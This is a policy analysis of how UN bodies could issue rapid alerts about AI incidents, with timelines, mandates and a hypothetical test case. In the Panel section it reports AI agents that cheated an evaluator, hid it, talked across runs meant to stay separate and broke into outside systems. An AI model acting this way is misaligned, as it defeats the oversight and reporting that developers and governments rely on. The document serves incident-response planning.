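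The objections concerned articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and a separate, non-binding resolution on ITU's role in the internet. Opponents feared that these would give governments an excuse to control content and would weaken the system in which companies, engineers and civil society help run the internet. ITU's leaders and the treaty's supporters answered that the text expressly excluded the content of communications. Many developing countries also preferred to hold these discussions at ITU, where they have the same vote as the United States, rather than in a dozen specialist bodies whose meetings they could not afford to attend.

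The security article required only that states "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks. Many governments refused to accept even that in a telecommunications treaty. A requirement to report AI incidents within 24 hours would be a much heavier obligation.

Some people still want to use this treaty for AI. *Call for AI red lines* (Hill, 2025), a submission to the expert group reviewing the regulations, supported binding provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. Before the Doha conference, members disagreed about whether to reopen the treaty or end the reviews. A group of African countries filed an amendment on the review process two days before the conference, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The outcome is not yet public.

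The Internet Society opposes new negotiations because it expects them to revive the 2012 split. It also wants ITU to limit its cybersecurity work to technical assistance and avoid duplicating other UN processes. This objection is fair if ITU would judge incidents or tell companies how to secure their systems, but weaker if ITU would only maintain a message format. National weather services already use such a format without giving ITU control over their warnings.

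Supporters of a larger role for ITU point out that someone will write the rules anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* argues that governance happens in standards bodies when governments can't agree on treaties, and that China has understood this better than others. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. That would be a handicap for an alerting host, because a developer in a hurry is unlikely to call an organisation it has never heard of.

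Alexander is more optimistic about the politics, arguing that open fights over internet governance are fading and that Europe and the Trump administration cooperated well in the Doha elections. But supporting an American candidate is much easier for the US government than letting a UN agency warn the world about an American company. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* describes negotiations so political that members rejected even wording on gender and digital inclusion that seemed harmless. Proposals on AI incidents would probably meet at least as much resistance.

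Opening the Doha conference, ITU head Bogdan-Martin urged delegates to help countries deal with technologies that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). ITU has to ask for its next strategy in 2030.

### ITU in the test case

At 02:00 UTC on a Sunday, it is night at ITU's headquarters in Geneva. It is morning at its regional office in Bangkok, but that office is closed for the weekend. ITU does not appear to run a duty desk for cyber or AI incidents, so unless the developer has a staff member's private number, it is no better off at hour 1 than it would be with ODET.

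If an ITU official does answer, ITU can reach the twelve governments more easily than ODET could. It has contacts, mostly for office hours, at the telecommunications ministry or regulator in every member state, including those without an AI agency. A regulator may not know much about AI agents, but it can call the phone companies and usually knows who runs the national computer emergency team, if there is one. In some countries, ITU helped create that team.

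The UN's separate talks on cyber security have a directory of national contact points, which governments discussed in July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. ITU would do better to ask permission to use that directory than to create a competing one.

ITU also has no clear authority to send an unverified warning about AI. The Flame case is a precedent for warning members, but an official working alone on a Sunday morning might not remember it. The official would probably also want approval from Bogdan-Martin. If a private call gets through, the first message might go out by midday.

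By hour 24, ITU's offices in Geneva and Bangkok have been closed all Sunday. If nobody took the first call, Bangkok staff might read an email around then, when their Monday begins, several hours before Geneva opens. The developer still has the only full set of logs. ITU could ask national computer emergency teams or a security company to examine them, as it did with Kaspersky, but it could not make the developer cooperate. ITU might hear about agents in a thirteenth country fairly soon if that country's regulator thought to call, but no rule would require it to.

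The request for silence could also be awkward if the developer were American and the US government asked ITU to wait. ITU's constitution forbids its staff to take instructions from governments, and its convention limits elected officials to two terms in the same post, so Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin will not need American support for re-election. But China might doubt that an American would refuse Washington's request, even if she did. Standing instructions for the duty officer would protect both Bogdan-Martin and the countries waiting for the alert.

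With five or more duty officers, a contact list and clear permission, ITU could send a first alert in Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) format within an hour. Staff in Bangkok could cover part of the night in Geneva. It would be harder to find enough engineers to check the developer's account, and to persuade governments to let them do so under ITU's name.

By day 7, ITU can do more. It can bring companies and governments into the same meeting, and it helps run the UN's working group on AI, which connects more than 60 UN bodies. Its staff can help a telecommunications regulator restore damaged networks, and a state that has joined the Tampere Convention can ask for equipment from abroad. ITU would have to look elsewhere for help for countries whose hospital records are missing.

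## Could the UN's scientific panel on AI issue rapid warnings?

ODET and ITU would both need outside experts to judge a developer's account of an incident. The UN already has 40 AI experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which its *FAQ* describes as an "early-warning system and evidence engine". So far the Panel's warnings have mostly concerned trends over months or years. When it assessed an incident, the Hugging Face breach, it published its brief 67 days after the attack became public.

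### What the mandate allows

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Panel for scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel should present these in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, including thematic briefs as it "deems necessary". The co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

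The Panel has a lot of freedom over its briefs. It chooses the subject and date, nobody at the UN has to approve the text, and the resolution sets no minimum length. In principle, the Panel could publish a one-page brief tomorrow stating that AI agents are active in hospital networks. It may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

A government that disliked such a brief could point to the word "including" and argue that briefs belong inside the annual report. The Panel reads the resolution as allowing briefs "in addition to" the report, and has already published one on that basis. This reading is sensible, because a brief that had to wait for the next annual report would be pointless.

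The Panel's mandate sets two firmer limits. The Panel may not deal with military AI, so it would have to stay out of an incident in an air force's network. It also may not prescribe policy. It could describe the traces that the agents leave behind, but an alert should also tell recipients to search their logs and keep copies. A government looking for an objection could call that prescribing policy, though this would be a harsh reading of the mandate.

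The resolution leaves open whether an urgent phone call from a developer counts as "existing research". It does not mention incidents, confidential information or contact points, and no company or government has to answer the Panel's questions. The first draft, from March 2025, asked for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field", as quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). Those words are missing from the version that governments adopted.

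Governments also left out the Panel's rules of procedure. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, and that the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves. They can do this as they go along for an annual report, but a panel that issued warnings would need to know beforehand how many members must agree to one.

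The Assembly can change these arrangements in 2027, when it may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference as part of its review of the Global Digital Compact. The current members serve until 11 February 2029, according to IISD.

### The first report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days later. According to a United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel with computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The forty members, most of whom had never worked together, met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. Three United Nations University staff helped draft and edit the report.

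The report covers seven fields, from AI science to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Its findings on who holds the evidence matter most for alerts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These countries would have to rely on others to judge whether an alert was credible.

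The Panel discussed incident reporting as one way to track AI systems after release. It mentioned public incident databases run by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and an upcoming European Union requirement that providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents. It noted that expanding these databases would follow the practice of other industries where mistakes are dangerous.

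Policymakers also face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma": they need evidence to make good decisions, but it may arrive too late to be of use. An emergency is an extreme case, and the Panel's way of working would worsen the problem. Ressa said at the launch that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is a good way to write a report that governments will trust, but in an emergency it would let the most doubtful members decide when a warning is issued.

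The published report uses a slightly looser standard, "broad consensus", which doesn't require every member to endorse every point. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the report for smoothing over disagreements and not explaining how members resolved them. They want the Panel to publish its method, including how it treats minority views. These rules would also help in an emergency, when members would have no time to write them.

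### The brief on Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's busiest week. According to its web page, the brief draws on public statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an outside investigation and wider research.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
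|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | METR publishes an outside investigation | 41 |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief | 67 |

Masaracchia gives the two July dates. The Panel took 62 days, counting from OpenAI's confirmation. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien date the attack itself slightly earlier, to 11 July.

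Much of the delay may have been outside the Panel's control. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it (Fortune, 2026). Two staff members of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted the only outside investigation and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Panel's brief followed 26 days later. This is fast for a careful text by a committee, and perhaps close to the best the Panel could do with its present methods.

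The Panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The agents had cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Global Issues reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

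According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more deeply worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping these agents therefore did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

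In the brief, the Panel also comes close to arguing for a global host. It noted that an AI failure in one country can affect others, and that each country or organisation sees too few incidents to spot every new pattern alone. It reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but presented them as options and made no recommendations. A host for alerts could also look for emerging patterns, since it would already receive the notifications.

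The Panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed below them. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, which is a reasonable trade-off for publishing sooner.

### What the Panel could not find out

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the public knew about the breach only because both companies chose to disclose it, and no existing policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell the public or even a government. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Panel's mandate does not entitle it to see what the EU received.

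The outside investigation was also limited. METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions and had said explicitly that it would not look for every root cause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The investigation still found that an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May and that the company missed several chances to spot the wider activity, as Jackson and Ford (2026) explain in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The Panel could repeat these findings but had no right to inspect the logs to verify them.

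The Medicare breach shows how much a company can leave out. OpenAI had known about it for at least 40 days when the Panel published its brief, and the public learned of it three days later. Unless someone at OpenAI or in the Australian government had told the Panel privately, its members wrote about one break-in by OpenAI's agents without knowing about another.

### How fast do other scientific bodies work?

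The AI Panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC's full assessments take six or seven years, according to Oweke, and those of its biodiversity counterpart take three. Governments review the drafts and approve the summaries line by line. The AI Panel avoids that step, so it can be much faster.

The table compares the Panel with bodies that had to work under more time pressure.

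| Body | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments request a report on 1.5°C of warming, December 2015 | Special report, October 2018 | 34 months |
| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Findings presented to the General Assembly, October 2013; full report, April 2014 | 31 and 37 months |
| The Panel | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July 2026 | Thematic brief, 21 September 2026 | 67 days |
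| International AI Safety Report | First Key Update, 15 October 2025 | Second Key Update, 25 November 2025 | 41 days |
| WHO emergency committee on Covid-19 | WHO learns of the outbreak, 31 December 2019 | Emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| WHO emergency committee on swine flu | The United States reports cases to WHO, 18 April 2009 | Emergency declared, 25 April 2009 | 7 days |

The AI Safety Report's figure is the least comparable, because its updates did not respond to a particular event. The report, which Bengio also chairs, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It added short updates because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report. They show that an experienced team with a draft already under way can publish about every six weeks, which is still slow for an emergency.

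Only the WHO committees work at close to the speed an alert requires. The Director-General picks the members from an existing roster of experts, asks them only whether the event is an emergency and what countries should do, and makes the final decision. A committee can meet by phone and doesn't have to write a long report. Disagreement can still delay its advice. When the Covid-19 committee first met, on 22 January 2020, its members disagreed, and a week passed before they advised declaring an emergency.

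However, WHO had already published a notice about the outbreak on 5 January, 17 days before the committee first met. After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA, despite its later failings, was passing on information from Japan on the first day, while the radiation committee took years to work out the health effects. In both cases, permanent staff sent the first warnings and the scientists gave their judgement later.

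### Assessment or alarm?

The main argument against letting the Panel issue warnings is that false alarms would damage its reputation. This happened to WHO after the swine flu pandemic of 2009 turned out milder than many had feared. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly concluded that the response had caused unjustified fear and wasted public money. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, partly to protect them from outside pressure, and this made critics more suspicious of drug companies' influence.

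The Panel would be open to similar suspicion. Four of its forty members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to Oweke. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but has not published the amounts they gave or members' individual declarations of interest. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. But if it cleared one developer or accused another, people would immediately want to know who employed the members involved.

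Members also have other jobs. Bengio is a professor in Montreal and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler. Members can write a report over several months, but they can't promise to be available at short notice.

Pressure from governments is harder to judge. Members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government. Oweke writes that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel, and richer countries opposed any. But the Assembly will decide on the Panel's future in 2027, and a government embarrassed by an alert in 2026 might hold it against the Panel then. The yearly report carries less of this risk because it seldom contains accusations against anyone in particular.

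Bengio's argument for keeping science separate from policy supports the same conclusion. At the launch, he said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and interfere with its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that the report is usable in both Washington and Beijing because it avoids them. But this separation is already hard to maintain. The press release for the brief quoted a member saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards", and UN News reported the same day that the Panel had "called" for this. A warning about a named company would be far more political than this statement.

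Staying silent could also damage the Panel's reputation. If members knew that agents were spreading through hospital networks but waited two months to publish, few people would excuse the delay as rigour. Bengio said that the IMF and the World Bank had earned a good reputation through caution, but that such caution might not suit the speed of AI. His point could also apply to his own Panel.

The best answer is to separate the advice from the alert. A small standing group could advise a host that has its own duty desk, and the host would decide what to send:

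1. The host receives a notification and sends an unconfirmed alert in its own name, without consulting the group.
2. The duty officer calls two or three experts on a rota and asks narrow questions. Does the developer's account fit the evidence, and could the agents still be spreading?
3. The experts reply within hours, and if they disagree, the host records both views.
4. The host corrects or updates its alert.
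5. Weeks later, the full Panel can write a brief on what happened.

Under this arrangement, the host, not the Panel, would be responsible for a mistaken first alert. The advice would also help the duty officer judge how certain and severe the threat is.

The resolution already allows working groups, so the Panel could probably start one without a new vote. It is less clear whether the group could examine a developer's confidential logs, since they are not existing research in any ordinary sense. The Panel's use of company disclosures for the September brief provides some precedent, and the Panel said in its first report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states. It would be safer to ask governments for explicit permission in 2027 and run exercises until then.

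A rota of ten people would be enough, or fewer if the host could also call on national AI institutes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 for the Panel as a whole, but even that would be too many to consult at short notice. Members who work for a rival of the developer would have to stand aside.

A more serious objection is that the Panel may have too few members with the right skills. Governments wanted a broad range of disciplines, so its members include doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist. Some of the computer scientists could assess an agent's behaviour, but tracing an intruder through a hospital network is a different skill. The rota would need security engineers from outside the Panel, whom a host could hire directly. The Panel would add credibility, because the General Assembly appointed its members and they come from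 37 countries. If an American and a Chinese scientist both found a developer's account plausible, governments would have good reason to believe an alert that they might otherwise dismiss as propaganda.

Tucker and colleagues also want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and ODET, which coordinates its secretariat. The firewall would matter more if ODET hosted the alerts, because an office under pressure to delay an alert should not be able to choose experts who would support the delay.

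### The Panel in the test case

The Panel has no duty desk and no list of national contact points. If the developer writes to its general mailbox at 02:00 UTC on a Sunday, communications staff will presumably read the message on Monday. Calling members personally is more promising. It is Saturday evening in Montreal, and members in East Asia and Australia are already awake, so a developer that knew several members would probably reach one by hour 1.

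A Panel member could explain the incident to other scientists but could not speak for the Panel or warn twelve governments. The Panel has no published procedure for urgent decisions, and the co-chairs would first have to find out whether enough members agreed. The member's best option would be to call Amandeep Singh Gill at ODET, who would face the same difficulties in reaching governments that ODET faces without the Panel.

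By hour 24, a handful of members could help if the developer let them see the logs. They might notice that the agents were still communicating, or that the developer had misread its records. But the developer could refuse, and its lawyers might object to sharing security details with people who work for competitors. If the developer's home government asked for silence, members could refuse to take instructions, but the developer could stop talking to them. If the incident spread to a thirteenth country, members would learn of it only through the press or a colleague. If the agents turned up in a military network there, the Panel would have to leave that part of the incident alone.

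By day 7, the co-chairs could ask the Assembly for a special discussion, as long as they had not used up their two updates for the year. Members could also brief governments informally, which small countries without their own experts would welcome. A written assessment would take longer. If the Panel worked at the same pace as it did on Hugging Face, it would publish about two months after governments needed the warning, and a second incident could have begun and ended by then.

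## Could the UN's existing round-the-clock watch centres carry AI alerts?

Nobody is on duty at ODET, ITU or the Panel when the developer in the test case calls, but the Secretariat's UN Operations and Crisis Centre (UNOCC) in New York is staffed at that hour. Its staff monitor world events for the UN's own leaders. They could probably start relaying AI alerts within weeks, but they have no way to check them. The IAEA in Vienna and WHO in Geneva run centres that check warnings and relay them for governments, and these centres show what UNOCC would need to add.

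### The watch room in New York

The UN opened UNOCC in January 2013 by merging its peacekeeping situation centre with its security department's communications centre. Willmot (2017), in *Improving U.N. Situational Awareness*, counted about 30 staff, including those in the watch room and a three-person analysis team. Some were on loan from other departments, such as those for human rights and humanitarian aid. Willmot helped set up the centre and wrote the study for the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

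The Watch Room operates around the clock. Its staff work shifts and take turns as duty officer at night, at weekends and on holidays, according to a United Nations job notice. They monitor news sites, reports from UN missions and information from governments. On weekdays, peacekeeping missions must file their reports by 5 a.m. New York time so that UNOCC can brief the Secretary-General and other senior managers early.

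Urgent news travels by "flash report". UN Department of Peace Operations' *Integrated Reporting from Peacekeeping Operations to UNHQ* (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. Someone in a peacekeeping mission tells the mission's own operations centre about a critical incident, ideally within an hour.
2. The operations centre may phone New York first. It then emails a short report, encrypted if the contents are sensitive.
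3. UNOCC passes the news to key staff at headquarters, including during "silent hours".
4. The mission sends updates as it learns more.

A flash report may contain unverified information as long as the sender labels it as unverified and checks it as soon as possible. UN duty officers already use this rule, and a host for AI alerts needs nearly the same one.

The problem with using the watch centres for AI alerts is who receives their reports. Flash reports go to UN officials, who use them to inform the Security Council and the countries that have sent troops or police. Watch officers sometimes deal with governments' missions to the UN in New York, but the procedure doesn't include warning a government about a danger on its own territory.

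An AI emergency might not count as a crisis under the procedure, which defines one as a situation that needs a UN-wide response and meets at least two of five conditions. Three of these concern UN staff and missions, and the others are serious harm to civilians' welfare and serious violations of international law. AI agents in hospitals in twelve countries might meet only the civilian welfare condition. UNOCC could still follow the incident, but the AI instructions would need their own trigger.

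Willmot judged the round-the-clock monitoring successful but found the analysis disappointing. The analysis team was too small, departments did not always cooperate, and UNOCC lacked the authority to make them. The Watch Room also has no obvious expertise in AI. The United Nations' *Political Affairs Officer* (2025), a notice for a more senior Watch Room job, lists experience in an operations room, data analysis and digital mapping, but not in AI or cyber security.

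Governments have long been wary of the UN gathering information about them. In 2010 Britain persuaded the UN's political department to give the Security Council monthly "horizon-scanning" briefings on possible trouble ahead. The Council stopped the briefings after 2013 because early warning was too sensitive. Governments should find AI alerts easier to accept, since the UN would pass on what a developer or victim had told it rather than predict which country might collapse.

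### What the cuts have done

UNOCC's staff numbers for 2026 are unclear. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) lists a Peacekeeping Situation Centre, the name of one of UNOCC's predecessors, in the office where UNOCC now sits, so UNOCC's core posts probably still depend on peacekeeping money. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed cutting the peace operations department's posts funded by the headquarters support budget from 472 to 398. The Assembly's budget committee backed the revised estimates with only minor changes, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025).

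Both advertised Watch Room jobs were temporary, one for six months and the other until 31 December 2026. UNOCC's chain of command is also temporary. The centre reports to the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, and the Secretary-General planned to pay for that post with donations from April 2026 until he leaves office at the end of the year.

The cuts could work in UNOCC's favour, because the UN already pays for several round-the-clock watch centres, and governments that have just voted to merge such centres will not be keen to pay for a new one at ODET. UNDSS's *Operations Assistant*, a notice from the UN's security department, describes a separate 24-hour centre that alerts the department's regional desks. The department had put its earlier communications centre into the 2013 merger and evidently wanted one of its own again. UNICEF's *Programme Associate (Watch), G-6, Fixed Term, OPSCEN/EMOPS,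 NYHQ* describes another centre, which the children's agency runs in three eight-hour shifts a day. Under the 2026 cuts, the security department planned to merge its monitoring work with similar work elsewhere in the Secretariat.

A new Secretary-General could change UNOCC's instructions quickly. Two days after taking office on 1 January 2017, Guterres issued a note on crisis management that gave UNOCC a central role (Hattotuwa 2017, *CiMAG Stocktaking*). Willmot thought that the Secretary-General has the authority to make such reforms, and that governments give a new one the most room to do so. Guterres's successor will have that chance in January 2027.

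### The nuclear centre in Vienna

The IAEA set up its Incident and Emergency Centre in 2005, expanding an emergency unit it had created after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The centre carries out the agency's duties under the 1986 notification convention, and its main audience is governments rather than IAEA managers.

Each country names a warning point, often a police or civil protection desk, that must answer at any hour. It also names one or more expert authorities that can send and confirm official information. These contacts exchange messages on USIE, a protected website that opened in 2011. Only registered users can post there, so a government reading about an accident at a Slovak reactor knows the message came from the Slovak authorities. The website has standard forms, and a common data format lets national computer systems exchange measurements automatically.

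On an ordinary night, the IAEA's centre relies on staff who are on call, including an emergency manager and specialists in reactors and radiation. This costs less than keeping a full team awake every night, and a reactor engineer can still question a report within minutes of its arrival. In a serious emergency, about 200 trained colleagues from across the agency can take shifts in the centre. The centre learns of roughly 200 events in a typical year, from governments, earthquake alerts and the news, and most need little more than a check.

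The IAEA tests the system with exercises at three levels. The simplest exercises check whether contact points answer, and others rehearse particular tasks, such as asking for assistance. The IAEA holds a full-scale exercise every three to five years. In June 2025, more than 70 countries spent about 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant.

The IAEA learned of the 11 March 2011 earthquake in Japan from its own seismic safety specialists about 90 minutes after it struck. It contacted the Japanese authorities, offered help and began relaying information on the Fukushima Daiichi plant the same day. The centre then worked around the clock for 54 days.

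The IAEA's messages were prompt but of limited use. The agency depended on what Japan told it, and a week into the crisis its director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo, partly to ask for better information. Governments also wanted to know what might happen next, but the IAEA's job at the time was to confirm and pass on official facts. In September 2011 its members asked it to provide analysis and likely scenarios as well. Australia would likewise have wanted an AI host to assess whether the agents could come back, as well as confirm that they had been there.

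### How WHO finds outbreaks

WHO looks for signs of disease without waiting for governments to report them. Its software, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, scans news sites and other public sources, and analysts remove duplicates and false leads. WHO has long estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

In the late 2010s, WHO estimated that its staff picked up about 7,000 signals a month (more than 80,000 a year), followed up 300 a month and investigated 30. From 2011 to 2018, it tracked 1,483 epidemics, or about 185 a year. WHO shares the work among its headquarters, six regional offices and about 150 country offices, and doesn't appear to publish a total headcount for it.

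When a signal looks serious, WHO contacts the country's focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times under the health regulations. WHO's experts then rate the risk separately for the country, the region and the world. Separate ratings would suit AI incidents, because a breach can be disastrous for one small country and unimportant everywhere else. WHO shares its findings with all the focal points on a secure website.

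At the start of Covid-19, WHO's detection worked well but its warning was slow. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and the scanning software found a report of the same outbreak. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January. It posted these details for all governments on 5 January and issued its first public notice the same day.

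| Step | IAEA, Fukushima | WHO, Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 11 March 2011, about 90 minutes after the earthquake, from its own specialists | 31 December 2019, from a local health website and a media report |
| First request to the government | 11 March | 1 January |
| Details from the government | 11 March, though incomplete | 3 January |
| First information to other governments | 11 March | 5 January |
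| Highest rating | 12 April, level 7 on the nuclear accident scale | 30 January, international emergency |

Both organisations first heard the news from someone other than the government responsible for reporting it. For AI, software that scans the news would have found Hugging Face's announcement, but it would have found nothing about the Medicare breach until the prime minister disclosed it.

The final ratings took about a month in each case. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 the day after the earthquake, level 5 on 18 March and level 7, the maximum, on 12 April. If the IAEA had waited for the final rating, its warning would have been useless. Three WHO reports in late January 2020 mistakenly described the global risk as moderate when the organization's experts had rated it high, and WHO had to publish a correction. Duty officers filling in forms on a night shift will make mistakes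 too, so corrections need to reach everyone who received the original alert.

### What could the UN reuse?

The two centres mainly have routines in common. Recipients can tell that a message is genuine and know where to find the important facts in it, and someone has recently checked that the phone numbers work. Staff who understand the subject can then ask the sender difficult questions. UNOCC already has some of these features.

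| Part | What exists now | Ready for AI within weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty desk | UNOCC's Watch Room | Yes, with written instructions and some training |
| Phone tree | UNOCC's contacts for waking senior UN officials | Yes |
| Secure channel | Encrypted email; the IAEA and WHO websites serve their own contacts | Email, yes; a protected website would take longer |
| Message format | The Common Alerting Protocol, which ITU supports | Yes, with the AI details in the description |
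| Drills | IAEA exercises to copy | Simple call tests, yes |
| National contact points | Separate lists for nuclear, health and cyber incidents | Partly, because governments must agree to the new use |
| Severity scale | None agreed for AI | No, but the first alerts can go out without one |
| Analysts | None on call for AI | No |
| Links to companies | No standing list of developers' emergency numbers | The numbers, yes; trust will take longer |
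| Permission to warn governments | None for AI | Yes, if the Secretary-General gives it |

Setting up national contact points will take the most letters and phone calls. UNOCC could begin by asking each government to name a desk that is already staffed around the clock, such as its nuclear warning point or national computer emergency team. The nuclear desks are especially suitable because many already have to answer test messages from the IAEA. A police officer on duty at one would need to know whom to wake, but wouldn't need to understand AI agents. UNOCC should not just copy the IAEA's list, though, because governments gave those numbers for radiation emergencies, and an officer who has never heard of AI alerts may think the first one is a hoax.

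Countries without a suitable desk could be reached through the UN's country teams. There are about 130 of these, covering more than 160 countries and territories, and the official in charge of each knows how to reach the government. This route is slow and depends on one person answering a mobile phone, but for a country with no AI agency it is still better than an email to a general mailbox.

A severity scale is the least urgent of the missing parts. Experts could spend a year debating how to compare stolen health records with a power cut. For the first alert, the duty officer mainly needs to know whether the agents are still active and whether the developer can stop them. Separate ratings for each country, like WHO's, could be added later.

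Handling alerts from companies is a bigger gap, because the IAEA and WHO both deal mainly with governments. UNOCC would have to take calls directly from developers and verify each caller's identity. Each large developer could register two or three emergency numbers, and the watch officer would always call back on one of them before sending any alert. With about ten leading developers, UNOCC could test every number in one afternoon each month.

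Analysts are the hardest part to supply. The IAEA can draw on hundreds of nuclear specialists in the same building, and WHO employs epidemiologists. The Secretariat has no comparable group for AI, so UNOCC would need a rota of outside experts, which the Panel could help to staff, with confidentiality agreements signed in advance. These experts would also need to practise working together, so that any rules preventing, for example, an American and a Chinese engineer from sharing files are discovered before an emergency.

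Money is a smaller obstacle here than at ODET. At ODET's average cost per post, two full-time coordinators to manage the contacts, drills and expert rota would cost about $370,000 a year, less than half the price of a new five-person desk. This estimate excludes payments to the engineers and assumes the Watch Room keeps enough staff to cover every shift.

The legal mandates and contact points of the IAEA and WHO cover radiation and health, so either agency would need its members' approval to carry AI alerts of every kind, such as a warning about AI agents in a tax office. Both would still have a role in some AI emergencies. The nuclear convention would apply if AI agents caused a radioactive release that could cross a border, and WHO would need to know if an attack on hospitals put patients at risk. UNOCC should therefore have both agencies' watch centres on its call list.

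### The New York centre in the test case

Suppose the Secretary-General has authorised UNOCC to send unconfirmed AI alerts, and six outside specialists take turns on call. Suppose also that the largest developers have the Watch Room's number and most governments have named a contact point.

At 02:00 UTC on Sunday, a watch officer answers the phone. The officer calls the developer back on its registered number and adds the specialist to the line. The specialist asks whether the agents are still running, what they can reach and what traces they leave. Within the hour, UNOCC sends an alert marked "unconfirmed" to the twelve contact points. It informs the Secretary-General's office at the same time but does not ask for its approval.

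If a country has not named a contact point, the officer calls its mission in New York and then the head of the UN's country team. Some calls will go to voicemail, but the officer can keep trying through the night, and the next shift can take over.

Without the authorisation and the specialists, the result is much weaker. The watch officer could still wake senior UN officials quickly, which already makes UNOCC faster than ODET or ITU, but they would hear a company's account with nobody to question it. The officials might then spend half of Sunday deciding whether they were allowed to tell anyone else.

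By hour 24, three or four shifts have followed up with the governments that have not replied. The specialists have questioned the developer and perhaps spoken to engineers at one or two victims. They still can't make the developer hand over its logs, so they may have to state how much of their assessment relies on the company's own account. If agents appear in a thirteenth country, UNOCC might hear from that country's contact point, the news or a UN office there. Any of these sources could miss the agents, but the Watch Room already follows the news and reports from UN offices every day.

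If the developer's home government asked UNOCC to stay silent, the request would come through the Secretary-General's office, where political pressure is as likely as at ODET. By then the first alert would have been out for hours. The government could still press UNOCC to leave details out of the updates, so the standing instructions should cover updates as well.

By day 7, UNOCC can arrange calls among UN departments and keep a shared record of what each affected country needs. A meeting of thirteen governments and a chief executive requires a more senior host, and Gill at ODET could chair it. The specialists have taken turns working nights all week on top of their regular jobs, so UNOCC would want a second group ready to replace them.

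An officer would be awake to receive a report of a second AI incident that night, but it would compete for attention with everything else the Watch Room handles. If armed men attacked a peacekeeping base in the same hour, the officer would probably deal with the attack first, because UN lives would be at stake and UNOCC exists to protect them. Governments that wanted AI alerts to go out even then would have to pay for a second person on duty.

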